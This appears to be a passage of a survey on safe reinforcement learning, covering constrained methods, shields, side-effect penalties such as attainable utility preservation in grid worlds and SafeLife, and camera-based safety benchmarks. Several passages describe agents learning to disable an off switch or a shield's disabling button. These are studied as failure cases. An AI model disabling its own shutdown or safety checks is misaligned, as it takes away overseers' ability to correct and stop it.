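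Jeddi and colleagues tried such methods with neural networks in grid worlds based on the 2017 suite, so neither a camera nor a physical robot can explain the failures. The limit was one or five collisions per trip where the obstacles stood still, and ten where they moved. SDQN, a Lyapunov method from 2018, reached a safe policy only at the end of training. Its failures may be due to the lack of a safe starting policy as much as to network error. The Lagrangian methods mostly broke the limit, although in one set of tests one of them met it at nearly all obstacle densities, with much lower reward. Jeddi and colleagues' own method, which added memory and an estimate of uncertainty, met the limit from the early episodes.

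The method also did better with an image of the board than with the agent's coordinates. This is weak evidence about how it handles vision, because the image showed the whole map and the coordinates gave only the agent's position.

In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) tested constrained methods in Safety Gym, OpenAI's 2019 set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movement. The agent had to reach a goal without entering hazards. The network-based methods were constrained policy optimization, which restricts each policy update to keep estimated safety violations near the limit, and two Lagrangian methods. All three took unsafe actions while learning. Their own algorithm, SPO-LF, took none in 200 runs and earned similar reward.

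The comparison was slightly uneven because constrained policy optimization and the Lagrangian methods limit the total cost of an episode, which can allow a few unsafe steps, while SPO-LF aims to be safe at every step. Wachi and colleagues also turned the Safety Gym arena into a 50-by-50 grid world before running SPO-LF, which is partly why their guarantee carried over to this richer simulator.

### Guarantees that allow for error

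The main reply to these objections, of which SPO-LF is an example, is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the values and still establish that the agent is safe with a stated probability.

Earlier methods of this kind used Gaussian processes, which estimate a quantity at untested points from nearby measurements and attach a margin of error. The agent moves only to places that are safe even at the pessimistic end of that margin. In Wachi and colleagues' 25-by-25 grid world, the Gaussian-process methods took no unsafe actions, while an agent that moved at random took an average of 49. On larger grids, such as one of 150 by 150 cells, the methods did not finish computing in a reasonable time. A grid of that size has 22,500 states, far fewer than the number of possible camera images.

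Gaussian processes also rely on safety changing smoothly from place to place. Wachi and colleagues point out that this is false for driving, where a pedestrian can make one spot dangerous while the spot next to it is safe.

SPO-LF predicts safety from features, a short list of measurements that the agent can take of nearby cells, instead of assuming that nearby cells are similarly safe. The agent learns how the features predict safety and enters only cells that are safe by a pessimistic estimate, that it can reach through other safe cells, and that it can get back from. The last requirement rules out harmless cells that have only dangerous exits. The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of features, five in the grid-world test, and not on the number of cells.

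The proof gives safety at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. In the grid-world test δ was 0.05, so the bound would permit an unsafe step in up to one run in 20. It also assumes that

- the features predict safety through a weighted sum and a known curve,
- the agent starts in a place already known to be safe,
- each action has a known, certain result, and
- measurement noise is well behaved, with enough varied data at the start.

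The assumption about features is the hardest to meet with a camera. In Safety Gym, the features came from a simulated sensor that measured the distance to the goal and the hazards. A network could learn features from images, but if it gave a glass door the same features as an open doorway, SPO-LF would calculate its margin of error from the wrong description. Wachi and colleagues call SPO-LF "still far from practical" for real tasks with continuous states and actions.

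### Shields

Another approach puts a separate program, called a shield, between the learning agent and its motors, and leaves the agent itself without a guarantee. The shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a rule. In a grid world where the agent pushes a box, the shield could block every push that would put the box in a corner. It could do this whether the agent uses a table or a network, or has not been trained at all.

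The shield needs the current state, information about which actions lead to harm, and at least one safe action to substitute. DeepMind's boards supply the state exactly, but with a camera the state has to come from a vision system, and the shield is only as reliable as that system. If an agent proposes ten harmful pushes in an episode and the vision system misses 1% of them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The misses may not be independent. If a shadow hides the corner, the shield could fail on all ten pushes.

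A shield also changes what the agent learns, because replacing an action is an interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. Their proof requires interruptions to fail occasionally so that the agent can try every action, but a good shield never lets a harmful push through. A Q-learning agent that records the executed action therefore gets no data on the blocked push. The push's value stays at its starting point in a table, while a network guesses it from other pushes. Either way, the agent may keep proposing the push, and will carry it out if the shield misses it or someone removes the shield. An on-policy agent does learn from being blocked, and may learn to stay away from the corner or, if the shield has a button that disables it like the one in the off-switch world, to press the button.

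## Side-effect penalties moved from grid worlds to a larger game

Unlike a shield, which can enforce only the rules someone has written for it, a side-effect penalty is meant to work without a list of forbidden acts. It lowers the agent's reward whenever the agent disrupts its surroundings. Researchers tested one such penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), on tabular agents in five small grid worlds in 2019 and on neural-network agents in a much larger game in 2020. AUP reduced side effects in the game too, but the size of the reduction varied widely between tasks, and some findings from the grid worlds did not hold there.

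### How the penalty works

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every task that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the one its designers wanted, even if nobody wrote it down.

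The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal i the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could collect under that goal after taking action a in state s. It then compares every action with a no-op, an action that does nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The agent trains on its task reward minus a scaled version of this penalty:

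R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, no-op), and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent on the box board has two auxiliary goals, one that rewards having the box in its starting cell and one that rewards standing in the top row. If the agent does nothing, the goals are worth 0.90 and 0.80. After it pushes the box into the corner, they are worth 0 and 0.79, so the penalty is 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91. Dividing this by the scale of 1.70 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a deduction of about 0.36 from the agent's reward. After a sideways push, the goals are worth 0.85 and 0.79, and the deduction is about 0.02. The detour also delays a task reward of 1 by two steps, which lowers its value by less than 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.996. The agent therefore takes the detour, although R still has no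 penalty for jamming the box.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had already proposed a related penalty. Where every action has a certain result, the reachability of a state is γ to the power N, where N is the number of steps needed to get there, or zero if the agent can't get there at all. Relative reachability compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing:

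penalty = average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

The exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other. That means about 2,500 pairs for a board with 50 states, and a billion billion for a world with a billion states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable beyond grid worlds. AUP needs only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal, so Turner and colleagues expected it to scale relatively smoothly.

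Both penalties depend on the no-op being a sensible baseline. Doing nothing leaves an agent on a board standing still, but it crashes a car on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent compared with that baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Results in the small worlds

Each of the 2019 grid worlds tested for one mistake. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, and a hidden performance score subtracted 2 points for the side effect.

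| Mistake to avoid | Q-learning, no penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, learned from experience | AUP with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling an off switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
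| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The version that learned from experience is called model-free because it had no program for predicting what its actions would do. It filled its tables with Q-learning over 6,000 episodes, taking random moves in the first 4,000. Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues used 30 goals by default, but five were enough in the crate world. This suggests that jamming the crate makes most goals harder to reach, because if goals had little to do with one another, a researcher would expect to draw an enormous number before finding one that discouraged jamming it.

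Relative reachability failed the vase test because its baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent kept being penalized for the difference until it put the vase back on the conveyor belt. AUP resets its baseline at every step, so it penalizes the rescue only once. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used this baseline and penalized gains in reachability as well as losses. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for using auxiliary goals.

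An agent that disables its off switch loses no options and gains many, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. Model-free AUP also counted gains but still failed, because the effect of the switch was delayed. The switch ended the episode unless the agent disabled it within the first two steps. If an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1 / (1 − γ) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because Qᵢ is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from then on, and so will disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1 point, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250.

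Turner and colleagues fixed this with inaction rollouts, which use a model to predict what happens if the agent acts once and then does nothing for several steps. They gave the agent a perfect model, which is easy to write for a small board but not for a warehouse.

Even perfect rollouts miss some delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to leave a house. The wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A step-by-step penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

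### Exact values replaced by a network

The same 2020 work compares exact values with a neural network's estimates on the same boards, which separates the effect of the network from the effect of a richer world. Its future-tasks method adds a reward for staying able to reach other goal states later. To keep the agent from interfering with events such as a person eating, the method counts a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have completed it after following a default policy, such as doing nothing.

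| World | Side effects with no added reward | With exact values | With a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

With the network, the agent still caused 12% of the original side effects in the simplest world and about 35% in the largest. The agent had no camera and the rules were unchanged, so this is the most direct evidence that approximation weakens this kind of penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the network runs used a lower discount factor (0.95 instead of 0.99) and, in the two-coin world, trained for a tenth as many episodes. The network was also tiny, with one hidden layer of 30 units in each of its two parts. But it ran in the one world where the exact method could not, and it prevented about two thirds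 of the side effects there.

### From dozens of states to billions

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife is still a grid, but it follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three live neighbours. Removing one cell can therefore make a whole pattern collapse or spread. The agent walks among the patterns and can create or destroy the cells next to it. Depending on the task, it earns points for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells.

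The agent's reward does not depend on what happens to green cells. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. A score of zero is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern adds roughly 4 points.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife. The 2019 boards had dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions, so a goal that gives every state its own random reward would have no pattern for a network to learn. Turner et al. replaced the random goals as follows.

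1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program saved pictures of the game screen.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and learns to rebuild it, learned to reduce each picture to a single number. That number became the one auxiliary reward.
3. A second network trained for 1 million steps to estimate the Q-values for this reward, and Turner and colleagues then froze it.
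4. A new agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The auxiliary reward was not chosen for any connection to green cells. The new agent learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common on-policy method that uses a neural network. Turner and colleagues also dropped the scale from the formula. They compared each action with a single no-op, without rollouts, as in the version that had failed the off-switch test. Their SafeLife tasks had no off switch, so the results could not show whether the fault remained.

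### Results on four tasks

The main baseline was PPO trained on the task reward alone. A third agent, labelled "Naive", received a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Agent with the simple state-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward than AUP |
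| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns near spawners, which create new cells at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, as it had in the small grid worlds. Turner (2022) wrote in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the method scaled with low overhead and no loss of performance on the intended task. That is fair for three of the tasks, but AUP earned less reward than PPO on the building task with more green cells.

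The 27.8% figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. When they later varied those settings on the same task, the default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects. Results also depended on which levels the program generated. A safer estimate for that task is a reduction of between a half and three quarters.

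Episode length also complicates the comparison, since an agent that acts for longer has more chances to break something. On the building task with more green cells, AUP's episodes averaged about 780 steps and PPO's 472. AUP caused 63% as many side effects as PPO in 1.65 times as many steps, or about 38% as many per step. Near the spawners, AUP caused 39% as many side effects in episodes 67% as long, or about 58% as many per step. AUP's reduction in side effects was therefore larger near the spawners when measured per episode, but larger on the building task when measured per step.

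The simple penalty did well in the first three tasks because nothing there changes by itself. The agent therefore caused almost every difference from the starting state, so counting changed cells approximates the hidden side-effect score. However, the penalty also counts harmless changes, such as moving a crate that the agent could move back.

In levels with spawners, the simple penalty failed in the same way that penalties had failed in small grid worlds, so this finding did carry over to a world with billions of states. In one of the 2018 grid-world tests, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with reachability or attainable-utility penalties measured from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because the person would otherwise eat it and so change the world. Wainwright and Eckersley penalized a SafeLife agent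 half a point for each changed cell in levels with spawners and red cells to remove. Its disturbance of the randomly growing yellow cells rose from 9% to 91% of the possible maximum, because it destroyed new cells to restore the starting position.

### What did not carry over

In the small worlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects without hurting the task. In SafeLife, one goal worked well but four or eight did poorly, which surprised Turner and colleagues. This doesn't necessarily reverse the 2019 finding, because the SafeLife experiment may not have tested the same thing. The random goals added in 2019 gave the agent different things to preserve. In SafeLife, the default autoencoder reduced the screen to one number, and the experiment computed every auxiliary reward from that number. The extra goals could therefore differ at most in scale, and adding them mostly gave the agent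 more networks with their own errors.

Side effects also tended to rise with the number of training levels. The main experiments trained each agent on eight levels, and Turner and colleagues also tried 16, 32 and a new level for every episode. With the one-number autoencoder, the reward fell too, perhaps because one number can't describe so many levels. A 16-number version looked better when every level was new, although with fewer levels, larger codes generally led to more side effects. The best code size for a few levels was therefore a poor guide to the best size for many levels, which is closer to what a warehouse robot would face.

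They also scored the agents on their training levels, so the four main results do not show whether the safe behaviour carries over to unfamiliar levels. They could have tested this with the 100 fixed test levels of each type that SafeLife includes. The runs with a new level for every episode partly answer the question, since an agent can't memorise levels it sees only once. Even in those runs, the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO.

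Choosing λ is easier in a grid world. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths in each world and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, but that score isn't available outside a test world. In the 2019 work, the scale gave λ a clear upper limit. Finishing the task ends the episode, which wipes out every auxiliary goal and makes the penalty equal to the scale, so finishing earns 1 − λ and isn't worthwhile once λ exceeds 1. SafeLife's version had no scale and no clear upper limit for λ. A final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

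### When the penalty is mostly noise

AUP subtracts one estimate from another, and the difference can be much smaller than the errors in the estimates. Suppose an action changes the true value of an auxiliary goal by 0.02, and the network's estimate of that change has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the penalty takes the absolute value, positive and negative errors do not cancel. The action's average penalty is about 0.081, about four times the true change. An action that changes nothing also gets an average penalty of about 0.080.

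A single pair of estimates would rank the more disruptive action as worse only 50.6% of the time. Averaging over more goals wouldn't help much, because separating 0.081 from 0.080 by two standard errors would take about 12,000 goals, even if the errors were independent. With enough goals, the penalty becomes about 0.08 for every action other than the no-op. This might help explain why extra goals did badly in SafeLife, though Turner and colleagues did not test it.

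If destroying a green pattern changed the value by 0.5, however, the same network would rank that action above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. AUP may therefore have worked in SafeLife because breaking a pattern there has a large effect, and it could still miss smaller damage.

The example assumes that the errors for the action and the no-op do not cancel. If the network overestimates both by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error. This can happen because networks often make similar errors on similar inputs. In SafeLife, freezing the second network kept its errors fixed while the agent trained, so the agent could learn to prefer actions whose effects that network underestimated.

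None of the five kinds of agent in the main SafeLife comparison received a fixed penalty for acting. Testing one that did would show how much of AUP's benefit comes from preserving options. The existing results are mixed. Turner and colleagues tried a variant that used a random weighted sum of the shrunken screen as its goal, with no autoencoder. It cut PPO's side effects by 48% near spawners but made no difference when the task was to remove red cells. They also found that AUP agents learned faster than PPO once the penalty began, and suspected that the penalty was guiding them towards the task as well as away from damage.

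### Capability and board size

Even without a penalty, how much damage an agent does also depends on how well it has learned the task. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh trained PPO and DQN agents on SafeLife building tasks for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and tested each on 13,000 episodes. The side-effect score is 0 if the agent leaves the green cells alone and 1 if it destroys them all.

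| Agent | Share of possible reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 0.70 | 0.24 |

More training made the agents better at the task but not reliably safer. The least destructive agent was the DQN trained the least, which completed only 4% of its levels. Among PPO's episodes, side effects were lowest when the agent earned almost none or almost all of the reward, and highest in between. Burden and colleagues suggest that an agent does the most damage when it only partly knows what to do. If so, a penalty that only slows learning could seem to make agents safer, and a fair test should compare agents that earn similar rewards.

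Their experiment provides much less evidence about board size. Twelve of the 13 difficulty settings used boards of 15 by 15 cells. The other used a 10 by 10 board and required no green cells, so any difference in results could come from the board's contents instead of its size. Burden and colleagues think that large boards with plenty of room may be easier to cross safely, which would make a cramped grid world the harder test, but results from these boards can't confirm or rule that out.

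### Cells instead of images

SafeLife gives the agent a window of 25 by 25 cells and the exact type of each cell. The benchmark boards are 26 by 26, so the window covers about 92% of the board. The autoencoder and Q-value network for the auxiliary reward did use shrunken pictures of the game screen, but these were clean drawings from above, with no shadows and no robot arm in the way, and the agent that did the task used the game's internal state. The SafeLife experiments therefore test whether AUP still works in a large world and with a neural network, but they barely test vision.

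Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no test of AUP itself on an agent that sees through a camera, though a limited search could have missed one. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged the early results of side-effect penalties promising but said important problems remained open. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced AUP's Q-values with scores from separate overseers and tested the resulting method on code editing and text-based games.

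The closest work that uses images is *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021), which concerns robots that move around and handle objects. At each step, the agent is penalized for any increase in the total distance between the objects and their starting positions, excluding the object it is meant to move. It recovers the penalty if it puts them back. This is a version of SafeLife's simple state-change penalty and has the same weakness wherever other things move. In a warehouse where people move boxes, the robot would be penalized for their work and could earn reward by undoing it. The penalty also requires the position of every object. A simulator can supply these during training, but a robot learning in a real warehouse would have to estimate them from its camera.

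## Whether safe behaviour survives when the agent must learn from images

Most of the agents described so far received cell contents, coordinates or distance readings instead of camera images. In the most direct comparison of the two kinds of input, agents that learned from images earned less reward and had more trouble keeping to a cost limit than agents that learned from measurements. But on most of the tasks, the image agents learned too little for anyone to test their safety.

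### What an image leaves to the agent

A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and no single one identifies a hazard. When an agent drives into something, it receives a cost, but the cost doesn't show which pixels indicated the danger. The network has to learn that from many collisions and near misses.

Different states can also produce the same image, a problem known as state aliasing. Suppose a person is standing behind a blind corner on 5% of a warehouse robot's trips past it. An agent that knows the exact state can drive fast on the other 95% of trips and never hit anyone. An agent that sees only the current image can't tell the trips apart, so if it always drives fast, it hits someone on 5% of them. To stay within a limit of one collision per 100 trips, it can drive fast on at most 20% of trips. More training would not help, because the image doesn't show whether anyone is behind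 the corner.

Memory can help an agent account for a person hidden behind a shelf if an earlier image showed the person walking there. In one of the grid worlds that Jeddi and colleagues used, the agent could see only 40 of the board's 256 cells at a time, and eight obstacles moved at random. Their method, which has a memory, stayed within the collision limit and the Lagrangian methods did not, though memory was not the only difference between them.

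Rare hazards make learning even harder. If a hazard appears in one image in 10,000, a run of a million images contains about 100 examples, and many of those will be nearly identical images from the same approach to the hazard. Testing also requires many examples. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 0.1% of hazards, a researcher needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. At one hazard per 10,000 images, that requires about 30 million images.

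### Small miss rates over many encounters

A miss rate of 0.1% sounds low, but an agent that works all day meets many hazards. Over 1,000 independent encounters, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of missing each of 1,000 hazards and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance is lower when errors share a cause. Suppose the hazards come in 100 groups of ten, and the agent either sees or misses a whole group. The chance of any miss falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, but each miss now covers ten hazards in a row. If a single cause, such as a dirty lens, decides all 1,000 encounters, the chance is only 0.1%, but a failure means the agent misses every hazard. The average number of missed hazards is one in all three cases, but when errors share a cause, accidents are rarer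 and involve more hazards at once.

An estimate of how often an agent misses a hazard can be far too low if its errors on different images are correlated. An agent approaching a hazard might get ten images of it, with a 50% chance of failing to recognise it in each. If those errors are independent, the agent misses the hazard in all ten about 0.1% of the time. If glare spoils all ten images in the same way, it misses the hazard half the time, which is about 500 times as often as an engineer would predict by multiplying the error rates for single images together.

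### The same tasks with and without a camera

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of input to train the same methods on the same tasks from *CRAX*, a set of eight simulated robot tasks with three-dimensional physics. The first input was a vector, a list of measurements such as the robot's speed and its distance from nearby hazards. The other two were 64-by-64-pixel colour images, one from a camera on the robot and the other from a camera outside it.

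The comparison covered four training methods. PPO ignores costs. PPOLag, a Lagrangian method, adjusts its penalty weight as it learns. P3O raises its penalty while the agent exceeds the cost limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with ten seeds for each condition and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

A comparison was possible on three tasks, all at the easiest of three difficulty levels. The table lists reward and then cost for the agents that learned from vectors.

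| Method | Reach goals among hazards | Push a block to a goal | Circle within a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 / 100.4 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 127.0 / 45.0 |
| PPOLag | 34.3 / 24.9 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 89.9 / 25.3 |
| P3O | 33.6 / 25.2 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 96.7 / 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 88.7 / 32.5 |

Every method earned less reward with the on-board camera than with vectors. With the outside camera, rewards were lower still, and no method learned to push the block. Results also varied more between seeds, and the cost limit was harder to meet, especially with the outside camera. The constrained methods therefore gave up reward without reliably becoming safe.

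The vector agents already had little room for error. Six of the nine constrained results in the table exceed 25, four of them by less than 2 points, so even slightly worse perception could push an agent over the limit.

The outside camera did worse, even though it can show parts of the arena that the on-board camera can't. This fits Hill and colleagues' earlier finding that a network generalises better when the view moves with the agent.

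### When an agent is safe because it does nothing

On the other five tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images. Even PPO, which has no cost limit, failed, so the safety methods can't be the cause. These tasks therefore don't show whether images make a safety method fail.

An agent that has learned nothing can still get a good safety score. In the hardest version of one CRAX task, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four feet off the ground. Five of the safety methods, all learning from vectors, earned a reward of 0.1 or less with costs between 1.1 and 1.6, while PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. A cost below 25 counts as safe, so all five passed, and P3O counts as the winner with its reward of 0.1. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, avoids this mistake by counting failure at a dangerous task as safe only if the robot is known to be capable of the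 same physical action.

Four of the five failed tasks involve walking. The vector includes the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, while the image agents had to balance using one small picture at a time. A real walking robot would normally have joint sensors as well as a camera, so learning from images may be less of a problem for such a robot than these failures suggest.

Even on the three tasks that worked, the image and vector agents differed in more than the form of their input. A single image doesn't show speed, so two states with the same positions and different speeds look alike. The image agents also used a different kind of network. Tomilin and colleagues searched for better training settings with vector agents only. For those agents, tightening the limit on the size of each PPO update raised the reward on the block task from between 25 and 34 to about 81 for three of the methods.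 A similar search with images might close part of the gap, and giving the agent several recent images would show how much of the gap comes from the missing speeds.

### Harder tasks and the ranking of methods

CRAX also compares methods at three difficulty levels, which shows whether the safest method on an easy task stays the safest on a harder one. All of these agents learned from vectors rather than images. The table counts the tasks, out of eight, on which each method kept its cost below 25. PPOPID is a variant of PPOLag that adjusts the penalty more steadily, and PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward.

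| Method | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOPID | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| PPOLag | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| PPOCost | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 |

PPOPID was the only method that passed all eight tasks at the easiest level, so a laboratory that tested only that level would have chosen it. At the middle level it failed four tasks, but on each its cost exceeded the limit of 25 by no more than 1.5 points. With a limit of 27 it would have passed every task at every level, so much of its apparent decline comes from the choice of limit.

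PPOCost declines much more. On the task of reaching goals among hazards, its cost rose from 10 at the easiest level to 50 and then 88. Its penalty has a fixed weight, so the method does not adjust to bring the cost back towards 25 when there are more hazards. On the easiest level, it had passed as many tasks as PPOLag. Greater difficulty can therefore reverse a safety result even when the sensor stays the same, so an experiment that moves from a small board to a camera has to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the sensor.

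### Learning to avoid harm in Doom

In HASARD, the benchmark built on the game Doom, all agents learn from first-person images. Its six tasks are to

- collect weapons without carrying too much,
- pick up health items and leave the poison,
- shoot distant targets without hitting neutral characters,
- jump between platforms above lava,
- descend a cave without a damaging fall, and
- blow up barrels when no bystander is near.

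Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with five seeds. The table gives reward, then cost, for three of the tasks at the easiest level.

| Method | Weapons | Health items | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.68 / 109.3 | 50.78 / 52.4 | 78.61 / 41.1 |
| PPOCost | 5.47 / 3.7 | 28.21 / 6.8 | 68.71 / 24.0 |
| PPOLag | 7.51 / 52.4 | 36.37 / 5.3 | 29.09 / 5.6 |
| PPOPID | 8.99 / 49.8 | 38.19 / 4.9 | 43.27 / 5.0 |
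| P3O | 8.60 / 40.7 | 37.90 / 4.8 | 46.52 / 6.0 |

PPOPID, which Tomilin and colleagues judged the most effective, cut PPO's safety cost by 54%, 91% and 88% on these tasks and kept 93%, 75% and 55% of its reward. An agent can therefore learn to limit its safety costs from images, at least where the task is learnable. HASARD keeps its tasks learnable by giving frequent rewards and offering a reduced set of button presses, whereas CRAX requires continuous control of a body.

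PPOCost failed in the opposite way from CRAX. On the hardest version of the weapons task, its cost was 0.05 and its reward was 0.04, so it had mostly stopped attempting the task.

HASARD has no version in which the agent receives the exact state, but Tomilin and colleagues also tested simpler images. When they gave each type of object a fixed colour, PPOPID earned 21% more reward on the middle level of the weapons task, at a similar cost. The colours remove the need to learn to recognise objects, but the agent's field of view is still limited. Because PPOPID steers the cost towards a limit, one would expect better perception to raise its reward rather than lower its cost, so comparing costs alone would have hidden the improvement. On the cave task, adding the distance to every point in the image raised reward by 34%, but this result is for PPO, which ignores safety.

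Some of the difficulty does not come from vision. On the hardest level of the health-item task, PPOPID earned 6.65 when it trained there from the start and 18.82 when it spent the same number of steps working up through the easier levels, even though the images on the hardest level were the same in both cases.

### A grid world where images worked better

The method of Jeddi and colleagues did better with an image of the whole board than with the agent's position alone, which seems to conflict with the CRAX result. But the image shows the obstacles. An agent that knows only its own cell has to learn where they are by hitting them, while one that sees the board can learn what an obstacle looks like and avoid one it has never touched. The image agent also had a much larger network.

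The two results are compatible because in both cases the agent did better with the input that showed more clearly where the hazards were. In CRAX this was the vector, which gave distances to the hazards, and on Jeddi and colleagues' board it was the image, which showed them. A fair comparison on the board would give one agent the full matrix of cell contents and the other the image, so that both had the same information.

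### Robots with pretrained vision

The agents in CRAX and HASARD learned to see from scratch, using only rewards and costs. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Many of them build on networks already trained on large collections of images and text, so they could need much less training to recognise hazards.

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models in 66 simulated scenes with hazards such as hot surfaces, fragile objects and table edges. They sorted every episode by whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a safety limit.

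| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

OpenVLA-oft, which has a pretrained vision-language network, did best on both success and safety. It still broke a safety limit in 21% of episodes, compared with 49% for ACT, which learns by copying demonstrations. One in eight of OpenVLA-oft's successes was unsafe, as were three in eight of ACT's. The weaker models' failures were often unsafe too, including more than half of ACT's.

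*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives examples of episodes that succeed but are unsafe. In one, excessive contact force lasts no longer than a single control step. In another, the robot moves something that is not part of its task, and it stays displaced until the episode ends. Both episodes would pass a test that measures only task completion.

To test perception separately, Lyu and colleagues changed the images but not the physical scene. They varied the lighting, surfaces and viewpoint, blocked part of the view, and added patterns designed to mislead the network. Safety costs rose before the success rate collapsed, so a robot with degraded vision could keep finishing tasks while moving more dangerously. The steepest decline came from changes to the scene itself, such as less space around the hazards, which demand better planning and control as well as better vision.

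These results are consistent with pretraining helping, but they don't isolate its effect, because OpenVLA-oft also differs from the other models in its design and in how it produces movements. A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same robot data, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models are safer. Lyu and colleagues found that they generally were, but *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which evaluates eight VLAs on automatically generated hazards, reports a tension between generalisation and safety. A robot may also recognise an object without acting on that knowledge. HazardArena tests this with pairs of scenes that require the same movement but differ in meaning, so that only one is dangerous. For instance, a robot might pour water into a cup in one scene and onto a live socket in the other. If a model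 treats both scenes alike, better vision won't fix the problem.

### Proving that a camera-guided aircraft stays on the taxiway

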